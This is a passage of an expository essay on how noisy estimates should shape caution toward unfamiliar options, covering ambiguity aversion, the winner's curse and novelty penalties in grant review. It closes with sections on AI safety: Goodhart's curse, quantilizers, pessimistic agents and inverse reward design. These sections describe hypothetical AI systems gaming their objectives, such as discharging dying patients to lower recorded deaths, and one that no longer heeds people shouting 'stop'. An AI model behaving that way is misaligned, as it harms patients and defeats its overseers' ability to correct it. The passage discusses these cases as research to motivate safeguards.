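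The best margin in their model works out as

margin = (σ²/τ²) × (d + ρτ²/2)

where σ is the error spread for the hard option and τ is the standard deviation of the true difference between the options. The familiar option's average lead is d, and ρ measures the agent's risk aversion. If the options are equally good on average and the agent doesn't mind risk, the margin is zero however large the errors are. This agrees with the earlier result that noise gives an option no advantage over a single competitor of equal value.

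Suppose a farmer has a familiar seed that earns $100 per plot. New varieties earn $80 on average, with a spread of $20, and the farmer cares only about average income. The best margin is then σ²/20 dollars. The table compares three ways of deciding when to plant a new variety.

| Error spread | Best margin | Income with no margin | Income with a fixed $20 margin | Income with the best margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
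| $10 | $5 | $101.1 | $100.7 | $101.2 |
| $20 | $20 | $99.6 | $100.5 | $100.5 |
| $40 | $80 | $96.7 | $98.7 | $100.0 |

With an error spread of $40, a farmer who trusts the estimates would do better to ignore new varieties. The fixed margin of $20 is too cautious when the estimates are good and too lenient when they are poor. But if the farmer faces all three situations equally often and can't tell them apart, he earns about 80 cents more per plot with the margin than without it. Compte and Postlewaite think many apparent biases are habits of this kind, which work well on average but look mistaken in a particular experiment.

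The farmer gains from caution because new varieties are worse on average. If they also averaged $100, any margin would lower the farmer's income. In Compte and Postlewaite's other case for caution, the options are equally good on average and the agent dislikes risk. With ρ = 0.02, the best margin would be $4 for an error spread of $20 and $16 for a spread of $40.

They apply the same reasoning to status quo bias, since people usually know the current arrangement better than its alternatives. They also apply it to procrastination. Future benefits are harder to judge than immediate downsides, so a cautious rule gives the benefits less weight.

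### When the best bias is optimism

Noise doesn't always justify caution. Gossner and Steiner (2016), in *Optimal Illusion of Control and Related Perception Biases*, adapt the framework of *Perceiving Prospects Properly* and reach opposite results. Their agent recalls, with some error, a probability that affects every available action, such as the chance of being talented. A mistaken belief does harm only if it changes the agent's choice.

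In one of their examples, a project's payoff is the agent's talent multiplied by the project's benefit, minus its cost. Suppose the agent's true talent is 1 and there are two projects, whose benefits and costs all come from the same normal distribution. An agent who believes their talent is 1.5 picks the wrong project about 6 percent of the time. An agent who believes it is 0.5 picks the wrong project about 10 percent of the time and loses about 2.6 times as much on average as the overconfident agent.

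An agent who can't avoid error should therefore lean towards overconfidence. Gossner and Steiner say the result differs from the earlier paper's because the misjudged probability affects the payoffs of all actions here, but affected the payoff of only one action there. A person deciding whether to try an unfamiliar project may misjudge both the project's chances and their own ability. The best corrections for these two errors can be opposite, so we can't tell from noise alone whether people should be cautious about new things.

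In *Risk Perception*, Netzer, Robson and colleagues (2024) show that a person can misjudge an unfamiliar gamble even when there is almost no noise. In their model, the mind turns each possible reward into an impression, then estimates the gamble's value from a collection of impressions. Misjudgments arise when the person doesn't distinguish all the possible outcomes.

Suppose a gamble pays $16 or $100 with equal chance, for an average of $58, and the mind records each reward as its square root. The impressions are then 4 and 10. Someone who understands that there are two outcomes squares each impression before averaging and gets the right answer. Someone who lumps the outcomes together averages the impressions first, gets 7, and concludes that the gamble is worth $49. If this person spends three-quarters of the time thinking about the $16 outcome, the estimate falls to about $30. More thought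 of the same kind won't help, because the error comes from merging the outcomes.

Netzer and colleagues predict that people will value gambles closer to their average payoff as they learn from experience to separate the outcomes, and they cite an experiment that found this. Their model could explain, without reference to selection, why people undervalue some unfamiliar options. But in the same model, lumping outcomes together makes a gamble look too good if impressions rise at an increasing rate with rewards over some range.

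### Noise and the choice of colour

Ellsberg's two-urn task is an awkward test of the view that caution corrects for noise, because the player chooses the winning colour. Suppose half the balls in the unknown urn are red, but the player misjudges that share by about 10 percentage points in either direction. If red seems to have a 45 percent chance of being drawn, black will seem to have a 55 percent chance. The better-looking colour will seem to have a 58 percent chance on average, so a naive player should prefer the unknown urn. A player who fully corrects for this error should be indifferent between the urns and have no reason to pay extra for known odds.

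Risk aversion doesn't explain a preference between known and unknown odds either, because a bet with two possible prizes has the same expected utility when the chance of winning is known to be 50 percent as when it is equally likely to be 40 or 60 percent. Compte and Postlewaite's rule assumes that players misjudge how much the whole bet is worth to them. They may do that with complicated investments, but it is less plausible when the prize is $100 or nothing.

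The decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out soon after Ellsberg's paper that players can remove the ambiguity by tossing a fair coin to choose the colour. They then have exactly a 50 percent chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. People who still prefer the known urn may have missed this, or they may dislike the unknown urn for some other reason.

Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023), in *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, tested whether people would choose differently if they understood the problem better. Subjects did not fully understand the problem, so their behaviour didn't reflect preferences alone. When the researchers clarified the task, choices moved towards the predictions of ambiguity-aversion models. If the usual preference for known odds were simply a misunderstanding, clarification should have moved choices away from those predictions.

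The noise account may still explain where the habit of avoiding unknown odds comes from. Outside the laboratory, people often can't choose which side of a bet to take, and the person offering it may know more than they do. Someone who has learned to avoid vague offers from strangers might also avoid an urn with unknown contents. This is plausible, but urn experiments can't confirm it because they don't record the experience behind people's choices.

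### Suspicion, competence and complexity

People may avoid the unknown urn simply because they suspect the experimenter has filled it with losing balls. Letting players choose the winning colour after someone has filled the urn rules out this trick, but not a general distrust of anyone who withholds information.

How people feel about their own knowledge seems to matter more. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that ambiguity aversion appeared when people evaluated a clear bet and a vague one together, and seemed to disappear when each person evaluated only one. In one study, people who saw two urns would pay about $24 to bet on the one with known odds and $15 to bet on the one with unknown odds. Separate groups who each saw one urn would pay about $18 for either. Compte and Postlewaite suggest that people notice that one bet is vaguer, and so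 apply their cautious rule, only when they compare the two side by side. But a rule meant to correct for error should also apply to a vague option that someone considers on its own.

Heath and Tversky found in 1991 that people often prefer a bet on their own judgement to a lottery with the same estimated chance when they know the subject well. A football fan, for example, might rather bet on a match than on a spinner. The fan doesn't know the exact odds of either team winning, so a general dislike of unknown odds can't explain this choice.

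Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, propose that people dislike betting when they know relatively little about something they could in principle know. Somebody could check what an urn contains, but not how a future coin toss will land. On this account, people may avoid an urn with unknown contents but like some bets that combine ignorance with pure chance, because the chance makes their ignorance matter less.

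Some people may avoid the unknown urn because they find it harder to think about. It resembles a compound lottery, in which one random event sets the odds of another. Halevy reported in 2007 that people who were averse to ambiguity also tended to undervalue compound lotteries with known odds. Aydogan, Berger and Bosetti, in *Unraveling Ambiguity Aversion*, ran two experiments on people with different levels of sophistication. Sophisticated subjects were still averse to ambiguity, but their aversion was not strongly linked to their attitudes to compound lotteries. Among less sophisticated subjects, attitudes to complexity explained part of the aversion. Difficulty with compound lotteries therefore seems to be only one cause of ambiguity aversion.

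### Losses and long shots

The preference for known odds is also less general than Ellsberg's examples suggest. In *Ambiguity Aversion Is Not Universal*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018) tested more than 500 people on bets with gains or losses at different probabilities. They found the usual aversion to ambiguity when gains were moderately likely. When the bets involved losses or small chances, people were mostly indifferent to ambiguity or preferred it.

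Part of this pattern fits the view that people correct for noisy perception. If they move vague probabilities towards one half, a vague 10 percent chance of a prize looks better than a known one, and a vague 90 percent chance of a loss looks less bad. But the correction would not change a probability of one half, where Ellsberg's aversion is best documented.

Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve measured the strength of ambiguity aversion by finding the known odds at which people were indifferent between a risky bet and an ambiguous one. Treating all the unknown possibilities as equally likely predicted choices best, and ambiguity aversion appeared only as a secondary effect. An experiment that only counts how many people choose the urn with known odds can make a weak preference look strong, because someone who would give up one cent to avoid ambiguity counts as much as someone who would give up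 $10.

*Information Gaps for Risk and Ambiguity* (Golman, Loewenstein and Gurney, 2018) offers an explanation based on attention that could account for both attraction and aversion to unknown odds. Gambling on something makes people think more about what they don't know. They avoid the gamble if those thoughts are unpleasant and may seek it out if they are pleasant. A fan might enjoy wondering who will win a match, while a patient might hate wondering about a test result. This makes the effect on novel projects hard to predict, since an inventor may enjoy uncertainty that worries an investor.

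Confusion can also attract people to uncertain bets. *Hypothetical Expected Utility* (2021) illustrates this with a game show in which a prize is behind one of three doors. The contestant picks door 1, and the host then opens door 2 or door 3, always avoiding the prize. Beforehand, a confused contestant treats "the host will open door 2" as if it meant only "the prize isn't behind door 2", and so gives it a probability of two-thirds. The contestant makes the same mistake about door 3, so a bet on either door being opened seems to have a two-thirds chance of winning, although exactly one of the two bets will win. The paper relates this mistake to overconfidence and to overbidding in auctions.

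### Whether people correct for selection

If caution about unknown odds were a learned correction for selection, people might also correct for selection in other settings. Experiments in which people bid for a company suggest that many don't. The seller knows what the company is worth and the buyer doesn't, but it is worth one and a half times as much to the buyer as to the seller. The buyer makes one offer, which the seller accepts if it is at least the company's value to the seller.

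*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with data from three versions of the game. In one version, the company's value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 1.50 to 6.00, with an average of 3.75, so the average company is worth about 5.63 to the buyer. The best offer is 3.00. A buyer who ignores selection would offer 3.56 and expect a profit of about 2.06 if the seller accepts. But sellers accept that offer only for companies worth less than 3.56 to them. Those companies are worth about 3.80 to the buyer on average, so the average profit when the seller accepts is about 0.23.

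Actual offers in this version were even higher than 3.56. In another version, the company's value to the seller is between 0.50 and 1.00, and the best offer is 1.00, which buys every company. A buyer who ignores selection would offer 0.81, because they don't see that a higher offer would also bring in better companies. Actual offers were even lower. The subjects therefore behaved roughly as if the seller's acceptance were unrelated to the company's value, and were not optimistic or cautious in general.

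*The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) complicates this result. In an ordinary common-value auction, bidders compete for something worth the same unknown amount to all of them, such as an oil field, and each has a noisy estimate of its value. The highest bidder has usually overestimated the value, and people in experiments bid far too much. The paper reports a version in which bidders know the prize but not the probability of winning it. The two auctions are strategically equivalent, yet bids in the second were consistent with the theoretical ideal.

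The researchers traced the difference to how people estimated the object's value, rather than to how they turned those estimates into bids. People may be more careful with uncertain probabilities than with uncertain values. If so, caution in Ellsberg's task may not carry over to choosing a novel project, since much of the uncertainty about such a project is about how valuable success would be.

### Novel proposals in grant review

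Grant review is a more direct test of how experts treat unfamiliar ideas. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran a funding competition for medical research at a leading American university. They randomly assigned 150 proposals to 142 expert reviewers, who produced 2,130 evaluations. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had not appeared together in earlier research.

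Highly novel proposals received lower scores. In an earlier working paper from the same study, the penalty was about 4.5 percentile points for each standard deviation of novelty, or roughly seven places in a ranking of 150. Perceived feasibility explained less than half of the penalty.

The study also found that reviewers gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own field, the opposite of what one would expect if they marked down whatever they understood least. Experts may see more weaknesses in familiar kinds of proposals. The researchers assigned reviewers at random, so differences between proposals can't explain this finding. But novelty wasn't assigned at random, and the novel proposals may have scored lower because they were worse.

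Whether the penalty was too large depends on how noisy the reviews of novel proposals were. If a flat deduction caused the average drop of 4.5 percentile points, it was about 0.16 standard deviations of the scores. Assume that novel and ordinary proposals have the same average quality and vary equally in quality, and that half the variance in ordinary proposals' scores is error. For a proposal near the top tenth, the deduction would then be right if the spread of errors were about 12 percent larger for novel proposals than for ordinary ones. If the spread were twice as large for novel proposals, the deduction would be much too small.

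A flat deduction is also the wrong correction for noise. Shrinkage lowers the high scores of noisy proposals and raises the low ones, leaving the group's average score unchanged. If novel proposals are as good as others on average, a lower average score means that reviewers are doing something other than correcting for noise. If novel proposals are worse on average, their lower scores could be accurate. To find out, a funder would have to support some low-scoring novel proposals and compare the results.

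Later studies have had mixed results. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2022) showed grant reviewers scores that supposedly came from other reviewers. The reviewers lowered their own scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Discussion could therefore make a panel more cautious than its members were at first, especially about proposals on which their opinions differ widely.

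Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is Novel Research Worth Doing?*, found that more novel manuscripts were more likely to be accepted at 49 scientific journals. Novelty may be less of a disadvantage once the work is finished and reviewers can judge the results. Another possible explanation is that researchers send unusual work to leading journals only if it turned out well. In the comparison of human and machine-written ideas, however, reviewers favoured the more novel group even before anyone had done the work, so experts do not always penalise novelty.

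## Reasoning about advanced AI: search over untried plans

The reviewers in the grant competition had 150 proposals to score. Some AI researchers worry about a future system that could compare many millions of plans for a broad task, such as running a company or curing a disease, and carry out the one it rated highest. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The system compares a very large number of plans.
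2. It ranks them with a value model learned from examples of what people want.
3. The model is least accurate for plans unlike anything in its training.
4. So the plan at the top is likely to be one whose value the model has badly misjudged.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem "Goodhart's curse", combining the optimizer's curse with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an online reference article, defines it as the tendency of a powerful system that optimizes a stand-in for human values to find the places where the stand-in is too high. The system finds these errors without looking for them, because they are unusually common among the very high scores it does look for.

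### Errors about facts and errors in the objective

Suppose a hospital wants a system to keep patients well, and the system's designers define the objective as having few deaths in the hospital's records. The system might overestimate how many deaths a new drug would prevent. This is a factual error, and the system can reduce it by running a trial or shrinking the estimate.

The system might also find that sending dying patients home lowers the number of recorded deaths. This plan would do what the objective rewards, so the system's estimate for it could be accurate. Shrinkage then couldn't correct the result, even though the designers would call it a mistake. A more capable system would make fewer factual errors, but it would also be better at finding plans like this one.

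Designers could instead define the objective as whatever people really want and have the system treat its current value model as evidence about that. Arbital calls this the obvious approach but warns that the definition itself may contain an error. In its example, designers define human values by reference to human brains. An early version of the system knows little about brains, so it treats people's complaints as useful evidence. A later version scans a brain, works out exactly what the definition implies, and concludes that it should give everyone heroin. People shout "stop", but the system no longer learns anything about its objective from their shouting. Better knowledge removed the uncertainty that had kept it away from a bad plan.

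Some factual errors may also remain, because a very large search tends to find the plans for which the system's prior or assumed error spread is wrong.

### How bad the top plan would be

The optimizer's curse implies that the chosen plan will tend to be overrated, but not that it will be badly misjudged. Suppose a system compares a million plans whose true values and estimation errors are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate will be about 6.9, and that plan's true value will average about 3.4, which still makes it an excellent plan and the best choice available. Arbital credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with this point, but says that nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse.

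El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that Goodhart's law depends critically on the tail of the distribution of the gap between the true goal and the measure. When the tail is long, optimizing the measure is more likely to work against the goal. Similarly, in the model of skill and luck, extreme performance stopped being evidence of skill when luck had a long tail.

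Even then, a plan that wins only because of an unrelated error is on average no worse than a randomly chosen plan, and many random plans would achieve nothing. For the top plan to be dangerous, the errors have to be connected with harm. The hospital example has such a connection, because the records omit what happens to patients at home. But examples can't show how common such connections are.

The evidence that value models are least accurate on unfamiliar options is good but mixed. The experiments with offline learning support it strongly, but in the drug searches the physics-based scores didn't seem to be less accurate for novel molecules. A model of what people want can't be based on comparable physics, so it is probably more like the offline agents.

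Search can find errors that nobody anticipated. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, mentions simulated creatures that learned to swim or walk by exploiting errors in the simulator's collision handling that gave them free energy. Those errors were in a hand-built model of physics, though, not a learned model of human wishes.

### Whether an agent has to search this way

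As with the strange answers in best-of-N selection, a small search will rarely include a plan that the value model rates far too highly, while a very large one almost certainly will.

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, objects to treating an agent as a planner attached to a separate grader. Suppose a grader scores plans by how many diamonds it expects them to produce. A planner that seeks the highest grade is aiming at grades rather than diamonds, so a plan that fools the grader meets its goal. Turner argues that designers can instead build agents whose values guide which plans they generate.

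A parent who wants their child to be happy, for example, thinks of a few things the child might enjoy. They don't search every possible plan for the one that would most convince them the child is happy. If they noticed that one of their ideas would only deceive them, they would drop it, because it wouldn't make the child happy. On this view, an agent's values don't need to work correctly for every conceivable plan, because the agent isn't searching for plans that exploit those values.

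Critics reply that considering only two or three plans isn't safe in itself, because some process had to generate those plans. If that process strongly favours plans that look good, the same problem can arise there. They add that training might give an agent values slightly different from the intended ones, and a capable agent could then do harm without fooling any grader. Some tasks may also require explicit search, because there is no human behaviour to copy and no safe way to practise.

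Turner's objection refutes the claim that every capable agent must search for the highest-rated plan. It doesn't help with agents that do search this way, and designers still have the difficult job of giving an agent the right values.

Some current methods for language models and robots explicitly rank options. Yu, Li and Wang tested a mathematical search in 2025 that ranks partial solutions with a verifier, and some robot planners of 2026 use a world model to search for the actions that seem to lead closest to a goal. But these systems rank options by correctness or distance from a goal, which are much narrower criteria than what people want. A language-model agent that writes out one plan and follows it doesn't compare complete plans.

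Selection may still have happened during training. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour received high scores, and Arbital counts this gradual adjustment as an implicit search. Gao and colleagues found that true quality rose and then fell under both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection. An agent could therefore have learned to exploit a scorer's mistakes even if it never ranks plans after training.

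Without a test on a system that searches through broad plans, this reasoning shows only that a high score is weak evidence that an unfamiliar plan is good when the search is very large and the errors are unmeasured. It doesn't establish the probability of disaster, which depends on how often the value model makes severe errors and how harmful the resulting plans would be. Researchers could learn more by having such a system rank plans in a setting where they can measure true values, then comparing its top choices with plans drawn at random. Good results from a small search would not be very reassuring, because rare errors might appear only in a larger one.

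### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a way to limit how hard a system optimizes. Her 2016 paper, announced in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), describes a "quantilizer". The quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by estimated value and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the same relative weights. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q approaches zero it becomes an ordinary optimizer over the actions in the distribution.

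If D(a) is an action's probability in the base distribution, the quantilizer's probability of choosing it can't exceed

D(a)/q

Multiplying each action's harm by its probability and adding up the results shows that a quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. That is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The designers don't need to know which actions are harmful, but they need a base distribution safe enough that 1/q times its expected harm is acceptable.

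Suppose a company's staff could propose many plans, which earn $50,000 on average with a spread of $20,000. One plan in 100,000 also causes a disaster that costs $10 million. The value model is accurate about earnings but mistakenly ranks every disastrous plan above all the others. An ordinary optimizer would choose a disastrous plan every time. The table shows what a quantilizer would do.

| Share of plans it picks from | Average earnings | Expected cost of disasters | Net result |
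| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | $50,000 | $100 | $49,900 |
| Top 10% | $85,000 | $1,000 | $84,000 |
| Top 1% | $103,000 | $10,000 | $93,000 |
| Top 0.1% | $117,000 | $100,000 | $17,000 |

The best of these settings is the top 1 percent, but a company that didn't know how often disasters occur couldn't work that out.

The limit also applies to brilliant plans. If 1 plan in 100,000 would earn a fortune, a quantilizer that picks from the top 1 percent will choose it at most 1 time in 1,000. It cannot choose a plan that the staff would never propose. MIRI acknowledges that making unconventional strategies less likely reduces the benefits of AI as well as the risks.

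The bound also weakens when a system makes a series of decisions. If a disaster requires one particular sequence of six actions, a system that quantilizes each action separately with q = 0.1 could make that sequence up to a million times more likely. Applying the rule once to whole sequences would restore the limit of 10, but there are far more sequences to rank than single actions. Quantilizers also do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad results.

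Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks with deliberately misleading objectives. The first rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, so an ordinary optimizer made it fall over. The second rewarded points in a pinball game, where a player could collect them indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The third rewarded a car for being far to the right, although it was supposed to reach a finish line.

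The quantilizers learned from the human demonstrations with the highest scores. They did better than the ordinary optimizer on all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation with the one-legged robot, but did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks.

Carey also shows that the guarantee requires a limit on how far the objective can underrate an action. Only the pinball task met this condition, yet quantilization worked best with the robot. The robot's success shows that quantilizing can help in practice, but it doesn't confirm the theorem. LessWrong's *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

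### Pessimism with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) proposes an agent that assigns a probability to each of many possible models of the world. The agent takes the most probable models, in order, until their total probability exceeds a chosen level β. It scores each plan by the lowest value that any of these models gives it, then chooses the plan with the highest score.

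Suppose there are four models. A familiar plan is worth 0.6 in all of them, while a new plan's value varies.

| Model | Probability | Familiar plan | New plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.60 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.6 | 0 |

With β = 0.8, the agent considers only A and B, so it chooses the new plan. With β = 0.95, it also considers C, in which the new plan is worth only 0.2, so it chooses the familiar one. If the probabilities are right, the new plan is worth 0.79 on average, which is 0.19 more than the familiar plan.

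An agent this cautious would explore very little, so it sometimes lets a mentor act for it. The mentor could be a person or a program already known to be safe. At each step, the agent samples one model of the world and one of the mentor, according to their probabilities, and calculates the value of following the mentor. It defers if that value exceeds its own cautious estimate by more than a random margin. If its cautious estimate is 0.6, the mentor's value is 0.9 and the margin is 0.2, the mentor acts. The agent also defers whenever every plan has a worst case of zero.

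Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of deferring approaches zero. They also prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't cause an event that has never happened before. The designers don't have to describe the event or know that it is possible, provided it belongs to a class the agent's models can represent.

The proof uses a copy of the true model, altered so that all rewards are zero forever after the event. Until the event happens, the altered model makes the same predictions as the true one, so no evidence can favor the true model over it. If β is high enough, the agent always includes the altered model, and any plan that would immediately cause the event has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses something else or defers to the mentor.

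β may have to be very close to 1. The chance of failure is at most (1 − β)/(c × w), where w is the true model's initial probability and c is the altered model's initial probability as a fraction of w. If c and w are both 0.01, guaranteeing a chance of failure of at most 1 percent requires a β of at least 0.999999. Having the mentor make every decision for a long initial period could help by raising w.

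The theorem applies to good events as well as bad ones. An agent cautious enough to avoid causing an unprecedented accident may also avoid producing the first cure for a disease, unless the mentor takes the decisive step. The agent can still improve on the mentor in familiar ways. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses heads or tails by tossing a coin, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however pessimistic it is.

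The guarantees also assume that one of the agent's models correctly describes the world and that the mentor won't cause the disaster. Performance is guaranteed only in the long run, with no limit on how long that takes. Cohen and Hutter say that the calculation is intractable except with very simple models, so a real system would need an approximation, and the guarantees might not hold for it.

### Inverse reward design

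An objective that works well in the situations its designer had in mind may be meaningless elsewhere. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, therefore treat the written objective as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to write objectives that produce good behaviour in the training environment:

probability of the written objective ∝ exp(b × average true reward of the behaviour it produces in training)

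The number b reflects how good the designer is at writing objectives. Given the written objective, the robot uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each possible objective is the true one. If two possible objectives would have led to the same behaviour in training, the robot can't use the written objective to tell which is the true one.

Suppose a designer tells a robot to reach a target quickly over dirt and grass, and the robot later encounters lava. A short route scores −2 before counting the one lava square it crosses, while a long route that avoids lava scores −5. Because the training environment had no lava, the robot has not learned how the designer values it. Suppose the robot assigns equal probability to values of −10, 0 and +10 for the lava square. The short route is then worth −12, −2 or 8, which averages −2, so a robot that plans for the average takes it. A robot that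 plans for the worst case compares −12 with −5 and takes the long route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass. The test maps were 5 percent lava, and the researchers counted how often the robot's route crossed lava. In the simplest version, the robot could recognise lava directly but had no instructions about it. In a harder version, the robot received 50 noisy measurements of each square, and the designer had built the objective from 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target squares.

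The robot that used inverse reward design entered lava less often than one that took the written objective literally, even in the harder version. Both did worse when the designer had first trained a program to classify each square as dirt, grass or target. That program sometimes labelled lava as a target, and its labels left out information that might have revealed the mistake.

In another test, two sensors agreed about every square in training but disagreed about lava, which one read as grass and the other as a target. The literal robot sometimes headed for the lava. The robot that used inverse reward design accounted for the fact that the training data couldn't show which sensor was right, so it went to a target on which both agreed.

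The method addresses errors in the objective directly, since the robot treats the objective as something to learn about. But it works only if the true objective, or something close to it, is among the possibilities the robot considers. The objectives in the experiments were weighted sums of each square's features, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that such sums might not be able to represent the true objective if the robot saw only colours. They also assumed that the designer's mistakes follow a simple pattern. If real designers make systematic mistakes, the robot could become confident in the wrong objective, as in Arbital's example of the brain scan.

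Worst-case planning also makes the robot avoid good surprises. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot would avoid a giant pot of gold just as it avoids lava. They expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be essential. In the example with two routes, the cautious robot always takes the long way and gets −5. If it could ask about the unfamiliar square before setting out, it would take the short route whenever the answer was 0 or +10, and its average would rise to about 0.3.
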